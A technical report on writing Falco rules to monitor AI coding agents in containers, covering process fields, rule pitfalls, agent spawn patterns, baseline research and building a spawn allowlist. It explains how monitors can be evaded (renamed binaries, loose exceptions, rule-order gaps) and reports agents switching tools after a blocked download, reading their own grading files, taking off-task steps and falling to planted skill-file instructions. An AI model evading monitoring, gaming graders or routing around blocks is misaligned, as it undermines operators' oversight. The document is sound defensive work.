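The rules in this report cover spawns, changes of privilege or namespace, and socket activity. A socket is a program's end of a network connection. Fields that begin with `fd.` describe an open file or connection.

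| Family and main system calls | Field | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spawns: execve, execveat | `proc.name` | The name the kernel keeps for the process | Which file ran |
| | `proc.exepath` | Which file ran | Whether its contents have changed, or which script an interpreter ran |
| | `proc.cmdline` | The arguments | The code in a script, or commands that arrive as input |
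| | `proc.pname`, `proc.aname[2]` | The parent and grandparent | Why they started the program |
| Privileges and namespaces: setuid, setresuid, capset, setns, unshare | `evt.arg.uid` | The user ID that a setuid call requested | Whether the call succeeded (`evt.res` shows this) |
| | `user.uid` | The user whose permissions the process has | Who originally started the work |
| | `thread.cap_permitted` | The capabilities the process may use | Whether it has used them |
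| Sockets: socket, connect, bind, accept | `fd.name` | The addresses and ports at both ends | What data passed between them |
| | `fd.sip`, `fd.snet` | The server's address, or the network it belongs to | Who controls the server |
| | `fd.sip.name` | A domain name associated with the address | Which of several sites at that address the program contacted |

A spawn can also change privileges. Running a program file with the set-user-ID bit changes the process's user during the spawn, without a setuid call, so a rule that covers only setuid will miss the change.

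Socket rules need a different test for success from spawn rules. Many network programs continue with other work while a connection opens. In that case, the connect call returns `EINPROGRESS`, which means that the attempt has started. A socket rule that copied `evt.res = SUCCESS` from the spawn rule would miss most of these connections. The `outbound` macro in Falco's default rules accepts both results, but it has long excluded private network addresses, so detecting an agent's connections to internal services requires a separate condition.

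### Process name and executable path

The process name is convenient but weak evidence. Linux keeps only the first 15 characters, so a program called `security-scanner` appears as `security-scanne`, and a rule that tests for the full name never matches. A running process can also change its own name. Anyone who can write a file in the container can copy curl to `/tmp/python3`, and it will run under the name `python3`.

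The executable path would reveal that copy of Python, because `proc.exepath` would be `/tmp/python3` instead of Python's usual location. Falco also resolves symbolic links in this field.

The process name and executable path also differ for scripts. If an agent writes `setup.sh`, makes it executable and runs it directly, the process name is `setup.sh`, but the executable path is the interpreter's, such as `/usr/bin/bash`. A rule that tests only for the name `bash` misses this script, though it would match if the agent ran `bash setup.sh`.

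The process name is sometimes more informative than the path. Many small container images use BusyBox, a single program that provides dozens of basic commands. In these images, `sh`, `wget` and `ls` can all have the path `/bin/busybox`, and only the name and arguments distinguish them. A good rule for an agent container therefore tests the path when a program has a fixed location, and also tests the name for programs like BusyBox.

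Neither field shows whether a file came with the image. For that, Falco has `proc.is_exe_upper_layer`, which is true if the executable is in the container's writable layer. The default rule "Drop and execute new binary in container" relies on this field. According to Falco (2025), the field works only with runtimes that use overlayfs, a common way of combining an image's layers. In an agent container, the rule will also fire when the agent runs a tool it has just installed for legitimate reasons.

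### User ID and login user ID

Falco reports two user IDs, `user.uid` and `user.loginuid`. `user.uid` determines what the process may do at the time of the event. Linux assigns `user.loginuid` when someone logs in, and every process they start inherits it. Running a set-user-ID program changes `user.uid` but not `user.loginuid`.

Because of this difference, two of Falco's own rules failed to detect ordinary users exploiting known flaws in sudo and Polkit, both of which can run programs as root on a user's behalf. The rules tested `user.uid`, but the set-user-ID bit had already changed it to root by the time the spawn event arrived. According to the Falco 0.44 release notes, the rules now fire because they test `user.loginuid` instead.

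The login user ID is less useful in an agent container because usually nobody has logged in. The container runtime normally runs as a background service with no login user ID, so the processes in its containers have none either. A test for "not root" still works, because an unset ID isn't root's, but the field can't show who gave the agent its task.

In a container with its own user namespace, a process can be root inside the container but an unprivileged user on the host, with a user ID such as 100000. Since version 0.44, both drivers consistently report the host's user IDs, so a rule that looks for `user.uid = 0` will miss a process that is root only inside the container.

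### Comparing a field with a list

Before version 0.44, a rule that tested a field against several prefixes had to repeat the comparison for each one. The new modifiers `anyof`, `allof` and `oneof` make such rules shorter. `proc.name startswith anyof (ssh, sudo, systemd)` is true if the name starts with at least one of the three. `proc.cmdline contains allof (curl, --upload-file)` requires both strings, while `oneof` requires exactly one match.

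The modifiers are easy to misuse with "not equal". Suppose an operator wants to match every program except bash and sh, and writes `proc.name != anyof (bash, sh)`. Falco expands this to `proc.name != bash or proc.name != sh`. No name can equal both, so at least one half is always true and the condition matches everything, including the two shells. The correct modifier is `allof`, which connects the two halves with `and`:

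| Process name | `!= anyof (bash, sh)` | `!= allof (bash, sh)` | `!= oneof (bash, sh)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| bash | True | False | True |
| sh | True | False | True |
| python3 | True | True | False |

With `oneof`, the result is the exact opposite of what the operator wanted. Only a shell differs from exactly one of the two entries.

An older form, `not proc.name in (bash, sh)`, is safer for an allowlist than `!= allof`. The two give the same result unless the list is empty, which can happen if a script fails to fill it in. All three modifiers are false for an empty list, so a rule with `!= allof` would never fire and nobody would notice. A rule with `not ... in` would fire for every program, which is a nuisance, but the operator would find the mistake within minutes.

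The `pmatch` operator, intended for directories, compares whole components of a path. `fd.name pmatch (/tmp/hello)` matches `/tmp/hello/world` but not `/tmp/hello_world`, whereas `startswith` would match both. The `regex` operator supports regular expressions, but it is considerably slower than the simpler operators, and the pattern has to match the entire value.

### Exceptions

Most rules need exceptions. Rule authors used to add these to the condition one by one, and some default rules ended in a long series of `and not` clauses, each for a program and a directory it was allowed to write to. Falco 0.28 added a separate section for exceptions. Stemm's *Falco Rules Now Support Exceptions* gives an example in which each exception pairs a program with part of a file path.

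An exception for the download rule could look like this:

```yaml
  exceptions:
    - name: package_mirror
      fields: [proc.exepath, proc.cmdline]
      comps: [=, startswith]
      values:
        - [/usr/bin/curl, "curl -fsS https://packages.example.com/"]
```

Falco pairs each field with the comparison and value in the same position. It then adds `and not (...)` to the condition, with both comparisons inside the brackets. An event must pass both to qualify for the exception. The operator can add more rows under `values`, and an event needs to match only one row.

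This exception is too broad. Curl accepts several addresses in one command, so an agent could begin with the approved address, add another and still avoid the alert. An exact match on the whole command would close this gap. In general, a model or an intruder can choose a command's arguments freely, so the reliability of an exception that checks only how a command begins depends on what the program does with the rest.

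Operators should also be careful when copying values from alerts into exceptions. Since version 0.45, conditions test the original bytes of a field, including unprintable characters, but Falco escapes or replaces some of these when it writes the alert. For example, a file name that contains a line break may look different in the alert. The `regex` operator still replaces invalid bytes before comparing.

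### Rule order

Several rules can match the same event, but by default only one raises an alert. Falco checks rules in the order it loaded them and stops at the first match, which the guide to Falco's rules repository calls "first match wins".

Rule order can interfere with containment. Suppose an operator writes a rule for unexpected programs in agent containers, and a response program pauses the container whenever that rule fires. The default rules usually load first, so if an agent downloads a program and runs it, "Drop and execute new binary in container" may match the event before Falco reaches the operator's rule. Someone receives an alert, but the response program doesn't pause the container because the alert has a different rule name.

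Setting `rule_matching` to `all` makes Falco check every rule and issue an alert for each match. This uses more processor time and produces more alerts, which is especially a problem on a node that is already losing events. A solution with less overhead is to load the agent rules before the default ones and put narrow rules before broad ones within each file. The response program should also accept alerts from the default rules that indicate the same problem.

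### Which rules load by default

The Falco project assigns each rule a maturity level. Since version 0.36, the standard rules file has contained only stable rules, which the project describes as less noisy and vetted by the community. In July 2025, 25 of the 90 rules were stable and 31 were incubating.

| Level | Loads by default | Examples that matter for agent containers |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Yes | A shell with a terminal in a container; a program that was not in the image; input or output redirected to a network connection |
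| Incubating | No | Changes of namespace through setns or unshare; unexpected setuid calls; package managers; curl and wget |
| Sandbox (experimental) | No | Known cryptocurrency miners; a shell started by a web server |
| Deprecated | No | Connections to addresses outside an approved list |

Falco's *Default Rules* lists the general rules for setns, unshare and setuid as incubating, so a default installation doesn't include them. It does include some narrower rules for container escapes. An operator who assumes Falco covers privilege changes by default could see no alerts for months and conclude that nothing had happened.

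Loading every incubating rule is not a good solution either. Agents install packages and use curl as part of their normal work, so the rules for those programs would fire constantly. The namespace and setuid rules are more promising because most coding tasks don't need those calls, although some browsers and sandboxing tools do. Once the incubating file is on the node, this configuration loads it but enables only those three rules. It also loads the operator's agent rules first:

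```yaml
rules_files:
  - /etc/falco/agent_rules.yaml
  - /etc/falco/falco_rules.yaml
  - /etc/falco/falco-incubating_rules.yaml
rules:
  - disable:
      tag: maturity_incubating
  - enable:
      rule: Change thread namespace
  - enable:
      rule: Change namespace privileges via unshare
  - enable:
      rule: Non sudo setuid
```

On Kubernetes, Falco's installation package can download the incubating file. The example command in the documentation requests versions 3 and 4 of the rule files, but Falco 0.44 comes with version 5.1.0 of the stable rules, so operators should update the version numbers before running it.

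The deprecated rules were templates for a network baseline, a list of the connections an operator considers normal. One compared outbound connections with approved addresses, networks and domain names, and another did the same for SSH, a protocol for remote logins. Operators had to study their own networks first, and some rules could never match until someone filled in the lists. With version 0.44, the project moved the deprecated rules to an archive folder, though the documentation still lists them.

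An agent container suits such a baseline better than most, because it may need to reach only a model provider, a code repository and a few package servers. Operators can adapt the archived templates, but they should check the logic. The template for server programs raises an alert only if the program and the port are both missing from their respective lists, so an approved program on an unapproved port causes no alert. Catching that case requires joining the two tests with `or`.

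## What AI agents look like at the process level

The download rule in the previous section missed one of its two cases because it required curl's parent to be a shell. To write better rules, an operator needs to know which programs an agent normally starts and how much these vary between tasks.

### An agent's process tree

Hernández and Lo Prete recorded a session in which a coding agent ran its loop five times in 10 seconds, using a new bash shell each time. The agent generated 64 execve events and a process tree several levels deep to produce the single reply that the developer received.

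The tree below has the same general shape, but the commands are invented. An arrow marks a process in which bash replaced itself with the command, as in the earlier download example.

```text
harness
├─ bash → git status
├─ bash → rg "load_config"
├─ bash
│  ├─ python3 -m pytest
│  │  ├─ git rev-parse HEAD
│  │  └─ make test-data
│  │     └─ python3 generate.py
│  └─ tail -n 20
├─ bash → sed -i ... config.py
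└─ bash
   ├─ python3 -m pytest
   └─ tail -n 20
```

Below the harness, this tree has 15 spawns but only 12 processes, because three of the processes ran two programs each. The difference matters when comparing published figures. In November 2026, while launching a product for this kind of monitoring, Sysdig said that about seven processes run behind each action in an agent's log. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* reports the figure without saying how it was measured. The session that Hernández and Lo Prete recorded averages almost 13 execve events per round. Neither number would make a good alert threshold, because agents differ too much.

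An agent may also start many programs before it does any work. In *Codex Asks What Linux It Is Running On 96 Times to Say "ok"*, grith, a company that sells a security tool for coding agents, asked two agents to reply with one word. Over five runs each, the median was 4 spawns for Claude Code and 111 for Codex. About 96 of Codex's spawns were `lsb_release`, a command that prints the name of the Linux distribution, and grith could not find the cause. Another seven were login shells, which each run the user's profile scripts on starting. In an earlier trace, *Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/\*/environ Reads*, grith attributed several of Codex's other spawns, such as `flatpak`, `tr` and `wc`, to those scripts.

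The counts come from one machine and a few versions, but an operator who left `lsb_release` off Codex's allowlist could receive about a hundred alerts when Codex gives a one-word answer. In a container, the profile scripts come from the image, so the operator can remove the ones the agent doesn't need.

In longer tasks, testing takes up much of the time. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 runs of Claude Code on coding tasks in containers, using two models. Bash commands took up 81 percent of tool time with the first model and 99 percent with the second. Tests accounted for 73 percent of Bash time with the first and 45 percent with the second, and package installation for about 10 percent. In at least 85 percent of the tasks with each model, the agent ran the same test command three or more times in a row, and in one case 56 times. A rule that counts spawns would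 therefore often flag an agent that is merely stuck on a failing test.

### When ordinary work resembles an attack

*When AI agents look like attackers*, published by the security company Sophos in July 2026, covers a week in which agents on customers' Windows computers triggered rules written for human attackers. Sophos counted the machines affected in each category. Among rules that block an action, credential access accounted for 56.2 percent of the hits and the execution of suspicious commands for 28.8 percent. Among rules that only record activity, the most common categories were evasion (38.5 percent) and command and control (34.0 percent), the category for contact with an attacker's server.

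Sophos gives these figures as shares, without totals. The blocking figures would fit a total as small as 73, with each machine counted once per category, so the sample may be small. The shares also don't show how often an agent sets off an alert, since Sophos doesn't say how many machines ran agents without any alerts. The individual cases are more informative.

| What the agent did | Rule | Sophos's response |
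|---|---|---|
| Claude Code used a browser skill that decrypted stored browser credentials through PowerShell | Creds_3b | Blocked it |
| Codex tried to download the official Python installer with certutil, then with bitsadmin | Lateral_1b, Exec_5a | Blocked both |
| Cursor wrote a script into the folder of programs that start at login | Persist_2a | Blocked it |
| Agents formatted PowerShell commands in a way that attackers use for disguise | Exec_16a | Narrowed the rule |

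Sophos considers the browser case almost certainly harmless and could not determine what the login script was for. It still wants many of these rules to keep firing because it considers decrypting credentials risky, whoever does it.

In the Codex case, when Sophos blocked certutil, the agent tried several variations and ten minutes later moved to a different tool. Such persistence used to suggest a human attacker, but it is now ordinary agent behaviour. In a Linux container, the equivalent might be trying curl, then wget, then a few lines of Python. One refused download could produce several alerts with different program names, so an operator should group alerts by container before deciding how serious they are.

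Even a full investigation sometimes can't determine whether activity was legitimate. Elastic, another security company, examined a Mac on which shells under Claude Code had sent a password to a temporary web address, opened a tunnel from the internet to a local service and installed a background job to keep the tunnel open. Either a developer managing a private dashboard or an intruder could have produced these events. Elastic advises keeping the alerts for tunnels and persistent jobs, and treating the fact that an agent started a child process only as context. Allowlists need the same caution, because a trusted process can have harmful descendants.

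Elastic notes that security tools on a laptop cannot distinguish an agent's commands from the developer's own, because both run under the same account. A dedicated agent container largely avoids this problem, since people rarely type commands in it.

### Identifying the agent

A rule about agents first has to recognise one, and the name of the running program may not be enough. Hernández and Lo Prete found a different kind of executable for each of their three agents:

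| Agent | Executable | Best identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A program bundled with Bun, a JavaScript runtime | Installation path |
| Codex CLI | A standalone program written in Rust | Installation path |
| Gemini CLI | The system's shared Node interpreter | The script named in the arguments |

Gemini CLI is the hardest of the three to identify, because `proc.exepath` is the same for every Node program on the system. A Falco rule has to look for the script's path in `proc.cmdline` instead. Elastic's published detection rule, *GenAI Process Compiling or Generating Executables*, lists many agents by name and, for Node, searches the command line for strings such as "mcp-server" or "langchain". This is reasonable for searching thousands of unfamiliar laptops, but it misses a home-made agent with an unusual name and can match a harmless program that has one of the strings in its arguments.

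Installation details also change. Zheng and colleagues measured copies of Claude Code that ran on Node, while Hernández and Lo Prete found a Bun executable. A rule written to match one would not match the other.

Behaviour alone is a poor way to identify an AI agent. Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. An installer, for example, also holds a network connection open while it runs commands. They tested 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components and 9 ordinary workloads on a Windows workstation. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks which remote service a program contacts, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of the runs. The test was small, and they do not use it to rank detectors, but it supports starting from a program's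 identity rather than its behaviour.

Once a rule has recognised the harness, a monitor can use process lineage to identify everything the harness starts. According to Sysdig's *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules*, the company's commercial product does this by classifying the agent when the session's root process calls exec and recording that process's ID with later events. Users of open-source Falco can partly replicate this by testing the names and paths of a process's ancestors.

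Process lineage fails to trace a command to the harness in two common situations. If a parent exits before its child, the kernel gives the child a new parent, often the container's first process, and the harness disappears from the child's ancestry. If the harness runs outside the container, commands enter through the container runtime, so the harness may never be an ancestor.

The container image works in both situations if each kind of agent has its own image. The operator also controls the image, but not the process name. However, the image identifies only the deployment, so an intruder's program in the same container has the same image name. It makes sense to choose an allowlist by image, then judge each spawn by its executable path and lineage.

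### The dispute over baselines

A baseline is a record of what a program normally does, which a security tool compares with new activity. In *Agentic AI tooling*, Magallon (2026) states that traditional baselines do not work for AI agents. Hernández and Lo Prete doubted baselines because prompts change, but Magallon goes further, arguing that an agent may take different steps even when it receives the same task again. Magallon, who also writes for Sysdig, writes that "the baseline becomes the sandbox boundary itself." He recommends strict limits on what the container can do, rules against specific harmful actions, and records of tool calls.

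ARMO, which sells a competing product, claims that a baseline can work if it covers a whole Deployment, the Kubernetes term for a managed group of identical containers. The tool then learns from all the containers together, and the profile survives when one of them ends. ARMO says the learning takes two to four weeks. But it accepts part of Magallon's case, warning that ordinary tools struggle with agents because agents' behaviour varies by design, and that each new release can restart the learning period.

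Both companies profit from their answer. The best independent evidence comes from the University of St. Gallen, where Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpy*, ran Codex on 77 tasks, three times each, with three models. They compared the commands, files and network hosts in each pair of runs. For each type, they calculated every item's share of the run's activity and then:

similarity = sum of the smaller shares ÷ sum of the larger shares

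A score of 1 means identical proportions, and 0 means nothing in common. With one of the models, runs of the same task scored 0.60 on average, while sets that included a run of a different task scored 0.30. The shares in each run add up to 1, so the two sums in the formula total 2. A score of 0.60 corresponds to sums of 0.75 and 1.25, so roughly three quarters of the activity overlaps.

This regularity contradicts Magallon's strongest claim, but it is not enough to build a baseline automatically. In one task, the agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. Two of the three runs used similar commands. The third started curl 32 times and head 7 times, and neither program appeared in the other two. An allowlist built from those two runs would have raised 39 alerts during the third. All three runs passed the task's tests, but the researchers judged the third run's web searches to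 be unrelated to the task, so an alert about curl might have been useful.

A baseline learned from past runs can also include unwanted behaviour. In 6 of 88 combinations of task and model where every run passed, the agent had read the files used to grade it. A tool that learned from those runs would treat reading those files as normal.

The evidence for narrow agents is more encouraging. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez et al., 2026) analysed records of agents' actions from twelve public datasets, each with only 6 to 42 distinct kinds of action. On a set of customer-service tasks, a single diagram of which action may follow which covered all the behaviour of four models. The researchers conclude that the harness, tools and tasks shape an agent's pattern of actions more than the model does. However, they studied tool calls, and a single call to a shell can start any program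 in the container. Their result therefore applies to processes only where each tool starts a small, predictable set of programs.

Rules against specific actions have also had mixed results. Bühler and colleagues replaced Falco's default rules with their own, which covered reading credentials, changing files outside the workspace, running programs from untrusted places, gaining privileges, and contacting unapproved hosts. They planted malicious instructions in the agent's skill files, which package guidance for a type of task. Falco detected the attack in 14 of the 18 runs where the agent carried it out, and raised no alerts in the 32 runs without an attack. The four misses were all the same attack, in which a script added a malicious address to the project's git settings. An allowlist of programs would probably have missed it too, since git belongs in a coding container.

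Falco's default rules did much worse in another study. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 agent sessions in containers and scored each by how many of the default rules it matched. The AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious session scores higher than a harmless one, was about 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Some attacks mainly changed text and left little trace in the kernel, which made the test harder. Even so, an operator who wants to rely on prohibitions has to write rules specifically for agents.

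King and colleagues also trained detectors on the kernel records, which scored between about 0.73 and 0.92 on types of attack absent from the training data. Typical harmless and malicious sessions looked much alike but differed at the extremes. One detector that also used application records dropped to 0.66 when the researchers changed the harness and model. It relied on the number of temporary files, which the original harness always created and the new one often did not. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found that detectors are rarely tested properly under such changes. Of the eleven it examined, eight had only limited testing under changed conditions and three had none.

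Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "baseline". Magallon's objection is strong against a profile of the order and frequency of an agent's actions. It is weaker against a process allowlist, which ignores both, so an agent can run the same thirty programs in any order and any number of times without causing an alert. The objection becomes strong again when the agent can install packages or write its own programs, because the set of programs then has no fixed limit.

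Magallon's alternative also requires some kind of list, because someone has to decide what the agent needs before restricting its container to that. An image without curl is in effect an allowlist that the agent cannot easily bypass. Sysdig's position is less absolute than Magallon's wording. Hernández and Lo Prete call behavioural profiling promising but unsolved, and the product Sysdig launched in November can hold "behavior drift" for human review.

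### How well an allowlist suits each type of agent

An operator needs to know how many programs each container requires and whether the agent can add more. A container that runs only Python can have a very short allowlist, but much of what the agent does through the interpreter will never spawn a process. In the bibliography task, one short piece of Python contacted an outside database 35 times within a single tool call.

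| Type of agent | How well an allowlist suits it | How to treat an unexpected spawn | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few fixed tools, no shell, minimal image | Very well | Urgent alert, and a good candidate for automatic containment | Limits on network destinations |
| Runs code written by the model in one interpreter, such as Python for data analysis | The list is short and stable but covers only part of the activity | Urgent alert | File and network rules for activity inside the interpreter |
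| Shell, one kind of task, fixed image | Well, if the list includes permitted parents | Alert for prompt review | A new test of the list with each image |
| General coding agent that installs packages | Partly: it suits the harness and the programs it starts directly | Record it, and alert if it coincides with another warning sign | Rules against specific harmful actions |
| Agent on a laptop with the user's account and browser | Poorly | Record it for investigations | Narrow credentials, and rules against specific harmful actions |

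The grade applies to the container, not the product, so an operator can improve it by splitting a broad agent into narrower parts. *AgentBound* (2025), an earlier system from the St. Gallen group, does this with MCP servers, separate programs that offer tools to an agent through a common protocol. It runs each server in its own container and enforces a declared list of what that server may access. A server that only queries a database can then have a strict allowlist, even though the shell may still need a loose one.

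Operators should reclassify a container whenever its agent gains a tool, a skill or the right to install software. If an agent can add these during a job, its container belongs in the wider category from the start.

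## Building the list of expected processes

An allowlist suits an agent that has a shell but does one kind of task in a fixed image, provided that the list also specifies which parent processes may start each program. This section uses the example of an agent that repairs failing tests in a company's Python projects. Its container holds a Python harness, a shell, git and the test runner pytest. The image already includes every package the projects need, so the agent has no reason to install anything while it works.

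### Choosing the scope and shrinking the image

The allowlist should apply only to this agent's containers. Falco can identify an image by its repository, its tag or its digest, which identifies one exact build. Tying the rule to the repository is better because the rule then covers new builds from the start, and its alerts show the operator if programs have moved. A rule tied to the digest would not cover containers from a newer build until someone edited the file. The digest is still useful in the alert text, where it shows which build was running.

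An early event may lack the image name. On nodes that run only agents, the operator can reverse the condition to match every container except those from a short list of system images. An event without an image name then triggers an alert instead of going unnoticed, but this also causes some false alerts when the runtime is slow.

The next step is to remove programs from the image, so that the operator has fewer to review and the agent has fewer to run. The full official Python image contains compilers and download tools, while the slim version leaves out most of them. If a package needs a compiler, the operator can build it in one image and copy the result into another. The operator should also remove package managers. Deleting pip, Python's package installer, is not enough, because Python comes with the ensurepip module, which can restore it.

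The remaining programs should have distinct paths. In an image based on BusyBox, an entry that lets the shell start `ls` may also let it start `wget`. An image with separate programs is larger but supports a much better allowlist.

The harness also needs its own path, because by default it would run in the same Python interpreter as the projects' tests, and Falco would report the same path for both. In this example, the harness has a separate copy at `/opt/harness/bin/python`, while the tests use `/usr/local/bin/python3.12`. It has to be a real copy because Falco resolves symbolic links.

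The container's first process also affects the list, because it usually inherits processes whose parents have exited. If the harness were that process, a test could start a child and exit, and whatever the child then ran would appear to come from the harness. The first process here is therefore tini, a small program that starts the harness and cleans up finished processes. Any program other than the harness that starts directly under tini is unexpected.

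### Recording spawns in a trusted setting

This rule records every spawn in the agent's container:

```yaml
- rule: Record repair agent spawns
  desc: Record every program that starts in the repair agent's container.
  condition: >
    evt.type in (execve, execveat) and evt.res = SUCCESS
    and container.image.repository = "registry.example.com/repair-agent"
  output: >
    Spawn | parent=%proc.pexepath path=%proc.exepath
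    command=%proc.cmdline container=%container.id
  priority: INFO
```

The operator should turn on JSON output and set `rule_matching` to `all` on the recording node. The default rules then keep working alongside the recording rule, and an alert from one of them is a reason to stop and investigate. Falco can also save the events in a capture file, which helps a reviewer see what a program did after it started. Version 0.44 added a size limit for these files, and according to Falco, a log message shows when a capture has reached it. Any later events are missing from the file.

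The tasks should come from the agent's real work, with each kind in roughly its usual proportion. Each task needs several runs, because an agent may use a program in its third attempt that it didn't use in the first two. The set should also include difficult cases, such as a merge conflict, a test that never finishes or a repository server that doesn't respond, because agents try unusual commands when the usual ones fail. If Falco dropped any spawn events during a task, the operator should repeat it.

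In a trusted setting, nobody outside the team can influence what the agent reads. The projects are known versions, the packages come from a checked mirror, and the container can reach only the model provider and a test copy of the repository server.

These precautions matter because if a recorded run was compromised, the attack's processes end up on the list as expected behavior. Suppose a planted instruction in one task makes the agent start a download tool from bash. If that entry reaches the list, the allowlist rule will never again report the tool under bash in any container with this image. Dropping rare entries does not solve the problem, because a malicious package in the image could start the same program in every task and appear hundreds of times, while many legitimate programs appear only once. If the team discovers that a recording was compromised, it should discard the whole recording,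 since nobody can be sure which other entries the intruder caused.

### Reducing the record to pairs

Tens of thousands of events are too many to read, but most are repetitions. The useful unit is a pair consisting of the parent's path and the new program's path. These commands count the pairs and then calculate three figures that help to show whether the recording was long enough:

```bash
jq -r 'select(.rule == "Record repair agent spawns") | .output_fields
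  | [."proc.pexepath", ."proc.exepath"] | @tsv' spawns.json |
  sort | uniq -c | sort -n > pairs.txt

awk '{ N += $1; if ($1 == 1) n1++ } END { print N, n1, n1/N }' pairs.txt
```

Listing pairs of parent and child processes is a compromise. A list of programs alone would let a test start any program that the harness may start. A list of complete lineages would be more precise, but agents nest shells and scripts in so many ways that new lineages would keep appearing.

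A test suite that creates a program in a randomly named temporary directory produces a new pair on every run. The operator could allow everything under the parent directory, but then any process that can write there can add a program to the allowlist. Changing the test or accepting the alert is usually better.

### Judging whether the recording was long enough

No recording contains every pair the agent will ever produce. The Good-Turing estimate, which biologists also use to judge how many species a survey has missed, gives the chance that the next spawn will be a pair not yet in the record:

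chance of a new pair ≈ n1 ÷ N

Here n1 is the number of pairs seen exactly once and N is the total number of spawns. This works because if we remove one spawn at random from the record, its pair would be new to the remaining record only if that pair had appeared once. This is true of n1 of the N spawns.

With illustrative numbers for the repair agent:

| Recording | Spawns (N) | Pairs seen once (n1) | Chance of a new pair | Expected unlisted spawns in a day of 20,000 |
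|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks | 40,000 | 60 | 0.15% | 30 |
| 400 tasks | 80,000 | 24 | 0.03% | 6 |

Doubling the recording cut the expected number by four fifths, because many of the pairs seen once in the first half appeared again in the second. Whether 6 is low enough depends on how many alerts the team can investigate properly each day. The estimate is also rough, because chance could easily have produced 15 or 35 pairs seen once instead of 24.

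The formula treats each spawn as an independent draw, but agents repeat commands. If an agent tries an unusual command 20 times in one task, the pair doesn't contribute to n1, even though no other task has used it. The operator can correct for this by counting tasks instead of spawns. If 40 pairs each appeared in only one of the 400 tasks, the next task should produce about 40 ÷ 400 = 0.1 new pairs. At 100 tasks a day, that makes 10 new pairs a day, which is a safer forecast than 6. Some of these pairs will cause several alerts.

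Both calculations assume that future tasks resemble the recorded ones. This can change overnight if the provider updates the model or the operator gives the agent a new kind of project or a new skill. To test the assumption, the operator can build a trial list from the first 300 tasks and count the unlisted spawns in the last 100. If the count is far above the forecast, the work was already changing during the recording.

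The estimate also applies only to the number of false alerts the list will cause. It can't predict how many intrusions the list will miss, because an intruder doesn't choose programs at random from the agent's past work.

### Reviewing each pair

Someone who knows the projects should look at every pair, starting with the rarest. The reviewer needs to find out which task used the program, whether the task really required it, and whether the program can start others or contact the network. Part of the repair agent's review might look like this:

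| Parent | Program | Times seen | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/opt/harness/bin/python` | `/usr/bin/bash` | 21,406 | Allow: the harness runs commands this way |
| `/opt/harness/bin/python` | `/usr/local/bin/python3.12` | 9,310 | Allow: bash replaced itself with Python to run the tests |
| `/usr/local/bin/python3.12` | `/usr/bin/git` | 1,846 | Allow: some tests read the project's history |
| `/usr/local/bin/python3.12` | `/usr/bin/dash` | 212 | Allow for one exact command |
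| `/usr/bin/git` | `/usr/bin/dash` | 2 | Refuse: git was running a hook |
| `/usr/bin/bash` | `/usr/bin/perl` | 1 | Refuse: the agent could have used sed |

A hook is a script that git runs at certain points, such as before a commit. Anyone who can write to the project's git directory can add one, so a shell under git should trigger an alert even though these two cases were harmless. Pytest is missing from the table because it is a Python script and has no executable path of its own.

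Even a clean recording can contain actions that nobody requested. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers on securing the environments in which agents run commands. One of those papers found that agents took harmless steps outside their task at rates of up to 17.1 percent under realistic prompts. A reviewer who accepts every pair with an innocent explanation will therefore build a list that allows more than the job requires. Rashidi also points out that every enforcement mechanism in the survey relies on an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in writing the policy. Having a second person review the list is an easy way to guard against such mistakes.

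### The list, macros and rule

The reviewed pairs fit in one file. The paths are examples, and the operator should take the real ones from the recording, because a program's path can vary between distributions.

```yaml
- list: repair_shells
  items: [/usr/bin/bash, /usr/bin/dash]

- list: repair_tools
  items: [/usr/bin/cat, /usr/bin/cp, /usr/bin/diff, /usr/bin/grep,
    /usr/bin/head, /usr/bin/ls, /usr/bin/mkdir, /usr/bin/sed,
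    /usr/bin/sort, /usr/bin/tail, /usr/bin/wc]

- list: repair_git
  items: [/usr/bin/git, /usr/lib/git-core/git,
    /usr/lib/git-core/git-remote-http]

- macro: repair_agent
  condition: container.image.repository = "registry.example.com/repair-agent"

- macro: repair_expected_spawn
  condition: >
    (proc.vpid = 1 and proc.exepath = /usr/bin/tini)
    or (proc.pexepath = /usr/bin/tini
        and proc.exepath = /opt/harness/bin/python)
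    or (proc.pexepath in (/opt/harness/bin/python, repair_shells)
        and proc.exepath in (repair_shells, repair_tools,
          /usr/bin/git, /usr/local/bin/python3.12))
    or (proc.pexepath = /usr/local/bin/python3.12
        and proc.exepath in (/usr/local/bin/python3.12, /usr/bin/git))
    or (proc.pexepath in (repair_git) and proc.exepath in (repair_git))

- rule: Unexpected spawn in repair agent
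  desc: A program started that is not on the repair agent's allowlist.
  condition: >
    evt.type in (execve, execveat) and evt.res = SUCCESS
    and repair_agent
    and proc.is_exe_upper_layer = false
    and not repair_expected_spawn
  exceptions:
    - name: version_lookup
      fields: [proc.pexepath, proc.exepath, proc.cmdline]
      comps: [=, =, =]
      values:
        - [/usr/local/bin/python3.12, /usr/bin/dash,
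           "sh -c git describe --tags"]
  output: >
    Unexpected spawn in repair agent | path=%proc.exepath
    parent_path=%proc.pexepath grandparent_path=%proc.aexepath[2]
    command=%proc.cmdline parent_command=%proc.pcmdline
    user=%user.uid container=%container.id
    digest=%container.image.digest
  priority: NOTICE
  source: syscall
  tags: [container, process, agent]
```

The macro covers the first process and 57 pairs. Some of these pairs, such as dash starting `diff`, never appeared in the recording, but a reviewer who accepts `diff` under bash has little reason to refuse it under dash. Grouping is reasonable for simple text tools but would be careless for programs that can contact the network. For this reason, `git-remote-http`, the helper git uses to reach a server, may start only under git and its helpers.

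The `proc.is_exe_upper_layer` test excludes programs in the container's writable layer from this rule so that Falco's default rule for new binaries, which has a much higher priority, can report them. Without the test, this rule would match first and report a newly downloaded program at NOTICE priority.

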